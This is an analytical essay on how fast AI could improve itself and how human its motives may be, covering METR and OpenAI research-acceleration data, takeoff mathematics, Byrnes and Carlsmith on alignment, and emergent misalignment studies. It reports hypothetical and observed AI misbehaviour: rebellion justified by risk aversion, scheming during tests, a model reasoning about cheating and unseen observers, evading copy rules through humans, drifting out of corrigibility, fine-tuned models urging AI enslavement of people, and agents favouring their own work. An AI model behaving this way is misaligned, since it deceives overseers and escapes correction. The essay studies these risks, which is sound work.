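Byrnes discusses three main failures. Human sympathy responds to cues such as faces and voices, so an agent that copies it might care about the wrong things. An agent whose sympathy is too narrow might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, while one whose sympathy is too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People also shut out suffering that is unpleasant to think about, and an agent with similar drives might do the same.

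The agent's good behaviour might also depend on a chance of being caught, which would disappear as it became more powerful. Byrnes finds some support for this worry in himself, because when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. But this happens even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and he will openly disagree with people who may think less of him for it. He concludes that pride in being honest could survive a huge imbalance of power if the drives were set up correctly. The evidence is thin, since it is mostly introspection and a few human examples, and nobody has had the power of a superintelligence.

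The third danger is that the agent's desire for human happiness would gradually outweigh its respect for human norms. An agent that would never drug people against their will might shift public opinion a little each year until people asked for the drugs. Byrnes answers that an agent that really valued those norms would notice what it was doing and object. He also argues that very weak sympathy would have no effect and very strong sympathy would override everything else, so some strength in between should work. But nobody knows what that strength is, and perhaps no strength would remain safe as the agent changes.

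Continual learning makes all three problems harder. If programmers keep correcting the agent's sense of right and wrong, their corrections will eventually be wrong in some situations. If they stop, the agent's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes leans towards continuing the corrections, partly because human values develop this way.

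As a different safeguard, one reader proposed making the agent so averse to risk that it would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that obedience could also be a gamble if another company might soon release a dangerous AI. If the agent had a 50% chance of preventing this by rebelling, but only a 30% chance by giving honest advice, which people might ignore, its risk aversion would give it a reason to rebel.

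### Why Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky

Byrnes still thinks alignment is more tractable than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky often compares AI training with evolution, which influenced what people want only indirectly, through the drives it shaped. Byrnes expects programmers to write an AI's drives themselves. They could write them badly, but they would have more direct control over what the AI wants than evolution had over human desires.

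Byrnes also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about the results. For example, someone who wants to be a good friend can apply all their intelligence to being one, without treating friendship as a rule to get around. He understands Yudkowsky to expect a highly capable AI to care only about outcomes, though he notes that one reader thinks this misrepresents Yudkowsky.

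If Byrnes is right, developers have more room for error in the values they give an AI. An AI that cared only about outcomes and ruled forever would need almost perfect values, but one that also respected people's choices could set up a long period of reflection and accept whatever people decided.

These differences leave him pessimistic. The listing for Liron and Byrnes's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (2025) gives his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 90%. His view of takeoff helps explain the high figure. He thinks a workable reward function probably exists, but that researchers would need most of it ready before brain-like AGI impressed anyone, because after that they would have at most two years to test it on the real system.

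## Language models: how fast they could improve themselves

Byrnes expects a brain-like design to overtake language models, but nobody has built one. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are all language models, which are neither copies of brains nor clean reasoners. Developers pretrain them on human text, then train them further by reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding exercises, where a program can check the results. Developers then run the finished models as agents.

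Building a language model mostly involves writing code, running experiments and comparing scores. Agents can now do part of this work, so each model can help build the next one.

### How a model helps to build its successor

One round of the loop goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher or an agent proposes a change, such as a new mix of training data.
2. Agents write the code to test it on a small model.
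3. Computers run the experiment while agents watch for crashes.
4. Researchers and agents compare the results and keep the changes that helped.
5. The company combines those changes in a large training run, which can take months.
6. The new model takes over the agents' share of the work.

No step requires anyone, including the model, to interpret the weights, so the opacity that Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected to slow takeoff does not stop this loop. But opacity lengthens each round, because of the retraining in step 5. It may also make the gains smaller, because people and agents choose changes partly by trial and error. How much longer rounds slow takeoff depends on the mathematics of the loop.

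### The returns parameter

Economists model research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In models of AI research, A is usually the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing power provides. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because adding researchers leads to more duplicated work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

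If AIs do the research, their number depends on computing power C and on efficiency, so L = C × A. With computing power held constant, the equation becomes

dA/dt = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Suppose efficiency doubles and λ is 0.6. The number of AI researchers also doubles, which multiplies their combined output by 2^0.6, or 1.52. If β is 0.4, ideas become 1.32 times as hard to find, the percentage growth rate rises by 15%, and r is 1.2. If β is 0.8, ideas become 1.74 times as hard to find, the growth rate falls by 13%, and r is 0.8.

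The value of r therefore determines whether successive doublings speed up or slow down. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the later ones take this long:

| r | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 | No limit |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | No limit |
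| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 years |

If r is below 1, progress continues, but slower than exponentially. If r is above 1, the formula gives an infinite value by a finite date. Yudkowsky's reinvestment series had the same threshold.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this model covers cheaper AI labour but not smarter AI. Developers could also use the labour to make AI systems more intelligent, so the model gives roughly a lower bound. But nobody can measure r precisely, and a small error near 1 changes the forecast completely. Even a good measurement would cover only a limited range of A, and r may change as A grows.

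### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company that trains new models improves its AI in steps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this difference changes the result. It calls the time needed for one step the "generation time".

Suppose a system starts with a capability of 1 and each round adds the square of its current capability. The continuous version of this rule (r = 2) reaches infinity by the end of the first round. The stepwise version gives 2 after one round, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each round takes three months, the system reaches 3.3 million in 15 months. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability stays finite over any period, because each round adds a finite amount and only a finite number of rounds fit into the period.

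A vertical asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ¼ and so on add up to 2 years, but the sum of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit. The size of each gain hardly matters, as long as the total gain has no upper limit. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which each round takes half as long as the last. If AIs did the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling took two years, the AIs would then think twice as fast and finish the next in one year, and after four years they would have completed infinitely many doublings.

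Nobody expects this to happen literally. Rounds probably have a minimum length. Suppose, for example, that each round raises capability by 20%, the first takes six months, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before until rounds last one month.

- At first, capability grows by about 44% a year.
- Over the next four years or so, the rounds shorten and the growth rate climbs. This is faster than exponential growth.
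- Once rounds take a month, capability grows ninefold each year. Growth is exponential again, but much steeper.
- Eventually the system approaches some upper limit and growth levels off.

The paper calls a sequence like this quite plausible and distinguishes loops by how long they take. Agents can redesign the software around a model in seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. The short loops soon run out of improvements if the model stays the same, as they seem to have done in the experiments with self-editing coding agents. The need to retrain therefore slows language models' self-improvement, and they need retraining partly because they are opaque.

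Progress could be worryingly fast even without an asymptote. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year. The paper also warns against taking rising growth rates as a sign of an approaching asymptote. Monthly growth could rise from 10% to 20% to 30% and continue in that pattern forever without reaching one. The paper suggests that governments require companies to report how long their rounds take.

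### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

The best-known forecast based on this loop is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its scenario, a leading company has AI that can do all its coding by March 2027, which makes its research about five times as fast. The company has AI that can do all its research that summer, and superintelligence by the end of the year.

The *AI Futures Model*, which the same team published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they now expected less benefit from partly automated research. In November 2026 they moved their dates earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that the intelligence explosion seems to be "happening in 2027 after all".

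Such large changes within 20 months show how sensitive these forecasts are to recent evidence. Others who followed the same evidence are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people have started to expect superintelligence that year. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI safety community still think the extreme risks are a few years away.

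### What METR found at Anthropic

Most of the evidence for the latest revision came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, staffing and unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They compared how fast that number grew before and after October 2025.

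| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth of the index for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across different ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The second and third rows come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which also reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The unreleased models matter a good deal because someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

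When overall progress doubles, research itself may have sped up by more than that. Suppose half of earlier progress came from more computing power and half from research. If the pace doubles while computing power contributes the same amount, research must be contributing three times as much as before. If AI caused only 80% of the increase, it multiplied research's contribution by 2.6. The multipliers in *AI 2027* refer to research alone, so 2.6 is a fairer comparison than 2. That would put Anthropic ahead of the scenario, by several months in thezvi's estimate.

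Anthropic's staff reported a much bigger effect on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. People often misjudge such effects, but both figures could be right. If a round of research takes 55 days of staff work and 45 days of computer time, a twelvefold speed-up of the staff work cuts the total from 100 days to about 50. Even infinitely fast staff could not cut it below 45 days. METR's Thomas Kwa makes a similar argument about coding, although some of his colleagues disagree. If half of a researcher's time goes on other work that has to keep pace with the code, faster coding can at most double the researcher's output.

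OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to computing power, this implies that agents multiply output by about 1.4 (1 divided by 0.7). Asked separately about staff, the researchers gave a median of 40%, which implies about 1.7 by the same reasoning. These are rough conversions of opinions, but they are much closer to METR's estimate than to a factor of 12.

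The METR study's one serious weakness is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

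The study also leaves r unknown. A company whose pace has doubled once may be at the start of an explosion, or it may have gained a useful tool and settled at a faster but steady pace. To tell these apart, METR would have to see whether the pace keeps rising.

### How long a task can an AI complete?

METR also produces the most widely quoted measure of AI progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to show how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and an agent usually finishes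 much faster.

The horizon has doubled about every four months. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. In November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgement.

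A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that ability is growing steadily. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the horizon kept doubling at the same rate through the harder range, the underlying ability was growing faster than before.

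Inside companies, the numbers are lower. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the type of work:

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
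| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

If one project needed all three and the chances of success were independent, an agent would complete it unaided about 7% of the time. This helps explain why OpenAI still describes people as central to its research.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasters have been badly misled. At an 80% success rate, the task length projected from METR's tasks is 33 times what OpenAI sees in practice, and the *AI 2027* figure is 111 times what OpenAI sees. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, while real research depends on context and has vaguer standards of success.

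Naam is right about the present level of ability, but a lower level would not by itself rule out a fast takeoff. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, agents would reach on real work in 20 months what they can do on METR's tasks now. Naam's more important claim is that the gap widened between June and October. If it keeps widening, ability at real research is growing more slowly than the benchmarks suggest, and forecasts based on them will be off by a growing amount rather than a fixed 20 months. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish whether this is happening.

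### Ten thousand agents and a shortage of new ideas

*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about as many hours as 440 people work in a year. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Hindustan Times) relays Anthropic's account of a similar effort in engineering, in which its Fable 5.2 model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder.

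These results show that a company can turn computing power into a very large workforce within days, as the L = C × A term in the model assumes. But both tasks suited such a workforce, because agents could work on many parts of the problem at once and use software to check whether a proof was valid or a program ran. Training experiments take longer, and their results are less certain. How much of the Navier–Stokes solution began with the agents is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the run is better evidence that agents can carry out an idea quickly than that they can find one quickly.

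Language models seem weakest at finding ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this directly for the research group Epoch AI. They chose a recent training technique, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and gave the problem it addresses to AI models that had never seen the paper describing the technique. The models could run their own experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' technique. The test covered only one technique, so the figure might differ for other problems.

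METR's November tests gave a similar result. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, a normal part of its staff's work, and Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the models' designs useful.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its everyday work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models scored 65% on average against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the next round, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 82% (Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). None of the six models tested fully met the standard on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred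 their own work to better work by people.

That last habit could matter a great deal in a loop that ran without human help. If agents decided which changes to keep in step 4 and favoured their own proposals, they would pass weak changes on to the next model, and the gain from each round would shrink. At present people catch many of these errors, which keeps quality up but slows each round to the pace of human review.

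Most of the evidence therefore suggests that AI speeds up human-directed research. METR reached the same conclusion about Anthropic, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. A shortage of original ideas would not stop this acceleration, because much progress comes from careful engineering and testing many small variations.

### Computing power, experiments and data

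Computing power limits how many agents and experiments a company can run, and the two now compete for it. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. Each of the heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day. Companies can buy more chips, but chip factories take years to build, so software cannot speed up the supply very quickly. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments.

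Adding more agents also cannot eliminate the time that experiments take. A small test may finish in an hour, but some improvements work only in large models, so researchers have to test them in large, slow training runs. But METR saw no sign that computing power, experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, which had changed several times as new information arrived, and Anthropic removed the details from the public version.

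Data may be the hardest limit to overcome. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that today's methods might not succeed on tasks without a clear score, even with unlimited computing power. If so, a language model could become superhuman at every task with a checkable answer but stay mediocre at the judgement that research also needs. Its own contribution to the loop would then level off.

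### What past improvements consisted of

The strength of the loop also depends on how much is left to improve. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. If agents could speed up improvements of that size, takeoff could be very fast even without new chips.

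Byrnes disputes these figures in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised in February 2026. He thinks most of the measured gain in learning efficiency came from two changes. One was the switch around 2018 from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. He estimates that everything else in the core learning method has brought less than a tenfold improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year.

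His main source, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), tested how much computing power individual innovations saved. According to a summary of the work, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the same two changes account for 91% of the total gain at the largest scale considered. Both save more as models get bigger, which can make progress look continuous when it isn't. Suppose transformers were 10 times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 100 times at the scale of 2025. Someone comparing the two years would record a further tenfold gain in algorithms, even if nobody had invented anything in between.

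Byrnes attributes the remaining gains to better data, small models that learn from larger ones, and tuning for particular chips. He argues that gains from tuning have a ceiling and are easy to count twice. If a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, engineers may get it back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but it only lets the company use its new chips as well as it used its old ones.

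Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a roughly 600-fold reduction. He suggests that this could come from a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for tuning and 8 for better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600 and says he did not check them in detail.

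Other estimates are higher, but they have moved in his direction. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, still finds that the computing power needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold, but agrees that better data may explain most of it. Over five years, 1.6-fold annual progress compounds to a factor of about 10, and tenfold annual progress to a factor of 100,000.

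Byrnes is mainly interested in what the history of language models implies for the brain-like AI he expects. One view is that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. Another is that thousands of person-years of small discoveries add up to efficiency gains of many orders of magnitude. If the second were right, a new design would start out very inefficient and improve gradually, which would make takeoff slower. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first view. He adds that much of their progress came from better training data, which a brain-like AI would not depend on in the same way. He admits that such an analogy is weak evidence.

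For language models, his argument points towards a slower takeoff. If the core learning method improves by only 30% a year, agents that did this work five times as fast would raise the gain to about 3.7-fold a year (1.3⁵), and they might soon use up the remaining ideas. Further gains would have to come from better data or reinforcement learning. METR's results are compatible with this, because progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, and the published evidence does not show which improvements were responsible. Agents could also get past this limit by inventing a successor to the transformer, though a model that recovers 15% of one human technique is probably some way from doing that.

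## Language models: how human their motives are

Language models acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict human writing, and they may acquire human motives the same way. A motive here is anything that leads a system to favour some actions or outcomes over others across many situations, whether or not the system feels anything. If pretraining gives models roughly human motives, developers have an easier job than they would with a clean reasoner or a brain-like agent, for which someone has to write the goal or the reward function. But if it only teaches them to write like humans, faster AI research will produce more capable systems whose aims nobody knows.

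### The argument from alien drives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect present training methods to produce aims that are not human at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, restated their argument in a December 2025 talk, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* His version has four steps:

1. AIs built with anything like current methods will have a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rated behaviour in training.
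2. The world such an AI would most like is one that people would consider worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over and create the world it wants.
4. A superintelligence built this way would therefore take over and leave nothing that people value.

The first step, like Benson-Tilsen's worry about unfamiliar minds, relies on the fact that different motives can produce the same behaviour until a system becomes more powerful. For example, a model trained to give helpful answers might come to value being thanked. A superintelligence with that motive could get far more thanks from machines built to say "thank you" than from people.

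*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the book's online supplement, warns against treating an AI either as a person or as a mere machine. It rejects the idea that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, because that assumes human emotions. It also rejects the idea that an AI would destroy people through a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky and Soares think a capable AI would know what its operators meant, but they worry that it wouldn't care.

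They give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as their example of a mind that is neither. In 1996 it gave up a pawn in a game against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, who called the move "wonderful and extremely human". Deep Blue had found the move by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it had no love of chess or sense of what looked creative.

Deep Blue's move shows that human-looking behaviour can come from an unhuman process, but it is weaker evidence about language models. The move looked human because it was good, and good players of any kind will sometimes find the same move. A language model's writing looks human because pretraining adjusted the model to match what people wrote, including their jokes, apologies and mistakes. That makes it more likely that the model resembles people internally to some degree, though it doesn't establish how much.

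### Human concepts as raw material

Carlsmith thinks the first step is plausible but less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. But early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a motive. A pretrained language model already has concepts of honesty, harm and fairness when developers begin to shape its behaviour, so training can use them.

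Researchers who look inside language models find patterns that correspond to ideas people recognise, although they are more likely to notice these than unfamiliar patterns. Language models have also been fairly easy to turn into reasonable assistants. Carlsmith complains that some people took threats by Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as strong evidence of alien motives, but did not change their minds when later chatbots behaved well.

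Having a concept is different from being motivated by it. A con artist needs a good grasp of honesty, and a model could likewise use its concept of honesty only to predict what people will believe. Carlsmith argues that human motives are available to models, and the example of evolution gives no reason to doubt this. He does not argue that training will select those motives.

Carlsmith also gives evidence that language models' motives may not be human-like. In one experiment, an OpenAI model wrote out its reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. It kept repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions", and in between it wrote that observers could not see its reasoning but might still run an analysis. Carlsmith says it is reasonable to read this as an alien mind that might betray its users, though he isn't sure how to interpret it.

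### Why imperfect values might be good enough

Carlsmith mainly disagrees with the second and third steps. He sees them as a new version of Yudkowsky's older argument, known as the fragility of value, that strong optimisation makes any omission from an AI's values disastrous, whether or not those values are human-like. For instance, an all-powerful AI that lacked only the human dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

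He accepts that it would be very hard to build an all-powerful AI ruler that people could trust. But he wouldn't trust a human in that position either, so the difficulty has little to do with the AI being alien. He also doesn't think developers should be building such a ruler. They are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions safely, and those assistants could help people work out what to do next.

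Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Carlsmith does not think this requires total obedience. A corrigible AI could refuse an immoral order, as a conscientious objector would, as long as it did not resist retraining or shutdown. Most people are not corrigible in this sense, since they object to being shut down, but most live peacefully with others. There may be several ways for an AI to be safe without having perfect values.

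The argument that strange motives lead to catastrophe also requires that the AI behave strangely in the situations that matter, and that it do so by seeking power. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers. A researcher can carefully alter a picture so that a classifier labels a gorilla as a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The classifier evidently processes images differently from people, but it still labels most ordinary photographs correctly, including many unlike those it was trained on.

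A member of the audience objected that image classifiers do not search. An AI that looks through thousands of plans for the best one is more likely to find the rare cases where its values go wrong, much as a program searching for actions could find the Scientist AI's mistakes. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a good reason to worry, but answered that an AI could use a rule to reject actions without trying to maximise anything. For example, an honest person may refuse to tell one lie even if it would prevent five later ones. If that person's idea of honesty is slightly unusual, they will reject a slightly different set of actions, which is rarely dangerous.

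The answer works less well for an AI with a long-term goal. If a rule forbids the AI from copying itself to another company's computers, it might persuade someone else to do the copying. Developers would have to rule out enough of these workarounds, and Carlsmith says it isn't clear how hard that would be.

He also says that nobody has shown that corrigibility is as fragile as values are supposed to be. Another questioner suggested that it might be, because a corrigible AI accepts changes to its values, including ones that make it less corrigible, while an AI that has stopped being corrigible resists being changed back. If each new generation of models had a 1% chance of permanently losing corrigibility, the chance of losing it within 50 generations would be about 40%. Carlsmith replied that people could counteract this with help from AIs that were still corrigible. That depends on having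 time to notice the change.

### What a fast takeoff changes

Carlsmith concedes that a fast takeoff strengthens the case for danger. He distinguishes between giving an AI new opportunities and giving it new abilities. Suppose a team has spent a year getting to know a brain emulation and now wants to put it in charge of something important. The emulation might behave differently in the new job, but it would still be the same mind. If the team also gave it an intelligence-enhancing drug on its first day, the year of observation would be much less useful.

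Ideally, developers would hold a model's abilities fixed, test it thoroughly, and only then give it more access and responsibility. But in a fast takeoff, its abilities and opportunities would grow together. Carlsmith also rejects the assumption that an AI with any ambition will try to seize power, because the attempt could fail and the AI might have something to lose. A fast takeoff weakens the deterrent effect of possible failure too, since an AI might quickly become capable enough to succeed easily.

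It would also leave less time to detect scheming, in which an AI behaves well during tests so that it can act differently later. Without scheming, researchers can train a model one way, test it in a new setting and learn how its behaviour carries over. A scheming AI would try to make those experiments misleading. In Carlsmith's version of a frightening takeoff, scheming begins at the same moment as a jump in ability.

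One questioner described a harder case based on *AI 2027*. Halfway through an intelligence explosion, language models invent a new design that works more like a brain. A rival has stolen the company's existing models, so the company has two months to put a million copies of the new design in charge of its research. Carlsmith agreed that safety methods developed for the old design might not work on the new one. The new design could also lose the benefit of learning from human text, because an agent that learned mainly from rewards would not pick up kindness from what it read.

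### The assistant as a character

Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant. Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 2* that a freshly pretrained model asked to name the largest island in Indonesia may continue with more trivia questions and a request to hand in the answer sheets. It has learned to continue any kind of document, and such questions often appear in quizzes.

Many researchers therefore think of the assistant as a character. A pretrained model can write as a nurse, a swindler or a bored teenager, and further training makes it write consistently as a helpful assistant. Developers specify some of the character's traits, and the model fills in the rest from the people and stories in its training text. On this view, the assistant's motives are roughly the ones such a character would have.

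Yudkowsky compares a language model to an actress behind a mask. An actress can play a saint without being one, and whatever is playing the assistant may have aims of its own. Byrnes thinks the comparison is misleading because people can predict something and then decide separately what to do about it, whereas a pretrained model simply writes what it predicts. His objection is strongest for a model that has only been pretrained, because later training that rewards results could make the model's output depend on more than what a person would have written.

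A human-like character would not necessarily be safe. Carlsmith points out that an AI's situation would be terrible for a human, since developers copy the AI, test it with deceptive scenarios, retrain it when they dislike its behaviour and switch it off. A character drawn from human writing might respond as a person would, with fear or resentment. The character view therefore provides an argument for something like the claim that AIs will resent unpaid work, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject because it assumes human emotions without argument.

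### What happened after training on insecure code

Researchers accidentally discovered a way to test the character view. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant writes code with a security flaw but doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

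The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and about 6% of the time on a wider set chosen in advance. It praised tyrants, recommended dangerous activities and said that AIs should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight selected questions.

In the most informative comparison, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the users said they needed insecure code for a security class. The model hardly ever gave misaligned answers after this training. So the code alone was not enough to cause the change, and what it implied about its writer mattered too.

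A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that before the extra training, the model treats the assistant as 99% likely to be a careful character and 1% likely to be a malicious one. A careful character leaves a hidden flaw in 1% of its programs, and a malicious one in 50%. After one flawed program, the chance that the character is malicious rises to 34%, and after two it rises to 96%.

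After 6,000 examples it would be practically certain, yet the trained model still gave acceptable answers to most questions. So training did not simply replace one character with another. The model may have learned a narrow habit of writing bad code and also partly changed in character.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives further support for this explanation. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after such training and found a pattern that was also strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely restored the model.

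The result has both human and alien features. The model's bad behaviour resembled that of a fictional villain, which is a human idea. But a programmer who starts hiding flaws in code does not usually start admiring dictators too, as the model did. Carlsmith likewise says the result is weird and not especially human, though shaped by human concepts.

This result is some evidence against the alien-drives argument, because when the training went wrong it produced familiar wickedness rather than an incomprehensible aim. But the researchers graded answers for wrongdoing that people would recognise, so a model with a strange preference could have gone unnoticed by giving polite, ordinary answers to all eight questions.

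### How reinforcement might wear away the inheritance

Byrnes agrees that current language models get their decency from human text. To illustrate how much they get from it, he guesses a model's chance of proving a difficult theorem at each stage of training. The last column converts his guesses into doublings.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | | |
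| After pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷-fold | 156 |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement on checkable tasks | 30% | 30-fold | 4.9 |

On these figures, pretraining's contribution is about 95%. Byrnes puts it at 99%, but he doesn't claim precision, and either number supports his point that later training mostly chooses among patterns of behaviour that pretraining has already created. He adds that training on feedback uses far less computing power than pretraining, and that developers sometimes penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained state. Reinforcement on checkable tasks uses more computing power, but he thinks most of it goes into generating attempts and that the training makes relatively few changes to the weights.

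The figures measure where ability comes from, but motives could change with much less training. The two later stages together make a correct proof 300 times as likely. If trustworthy behaviour were nine times as common as treacherous behaviour in a pretrained model, an 81-fold change in the odds would make treacherous behaviour nine times as common as trustworthy behaviour.

Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: behaviour that is nice and stays nice, behaviour that is nice only until there is something to gain from betrayal, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. Byrnes argues that the first kind is much more common than the second, because people who write kindly are usually not plotting anything. Training on feedback removes most of the third kind but doesn't change the balance between the first two, because they look the same to a rater.

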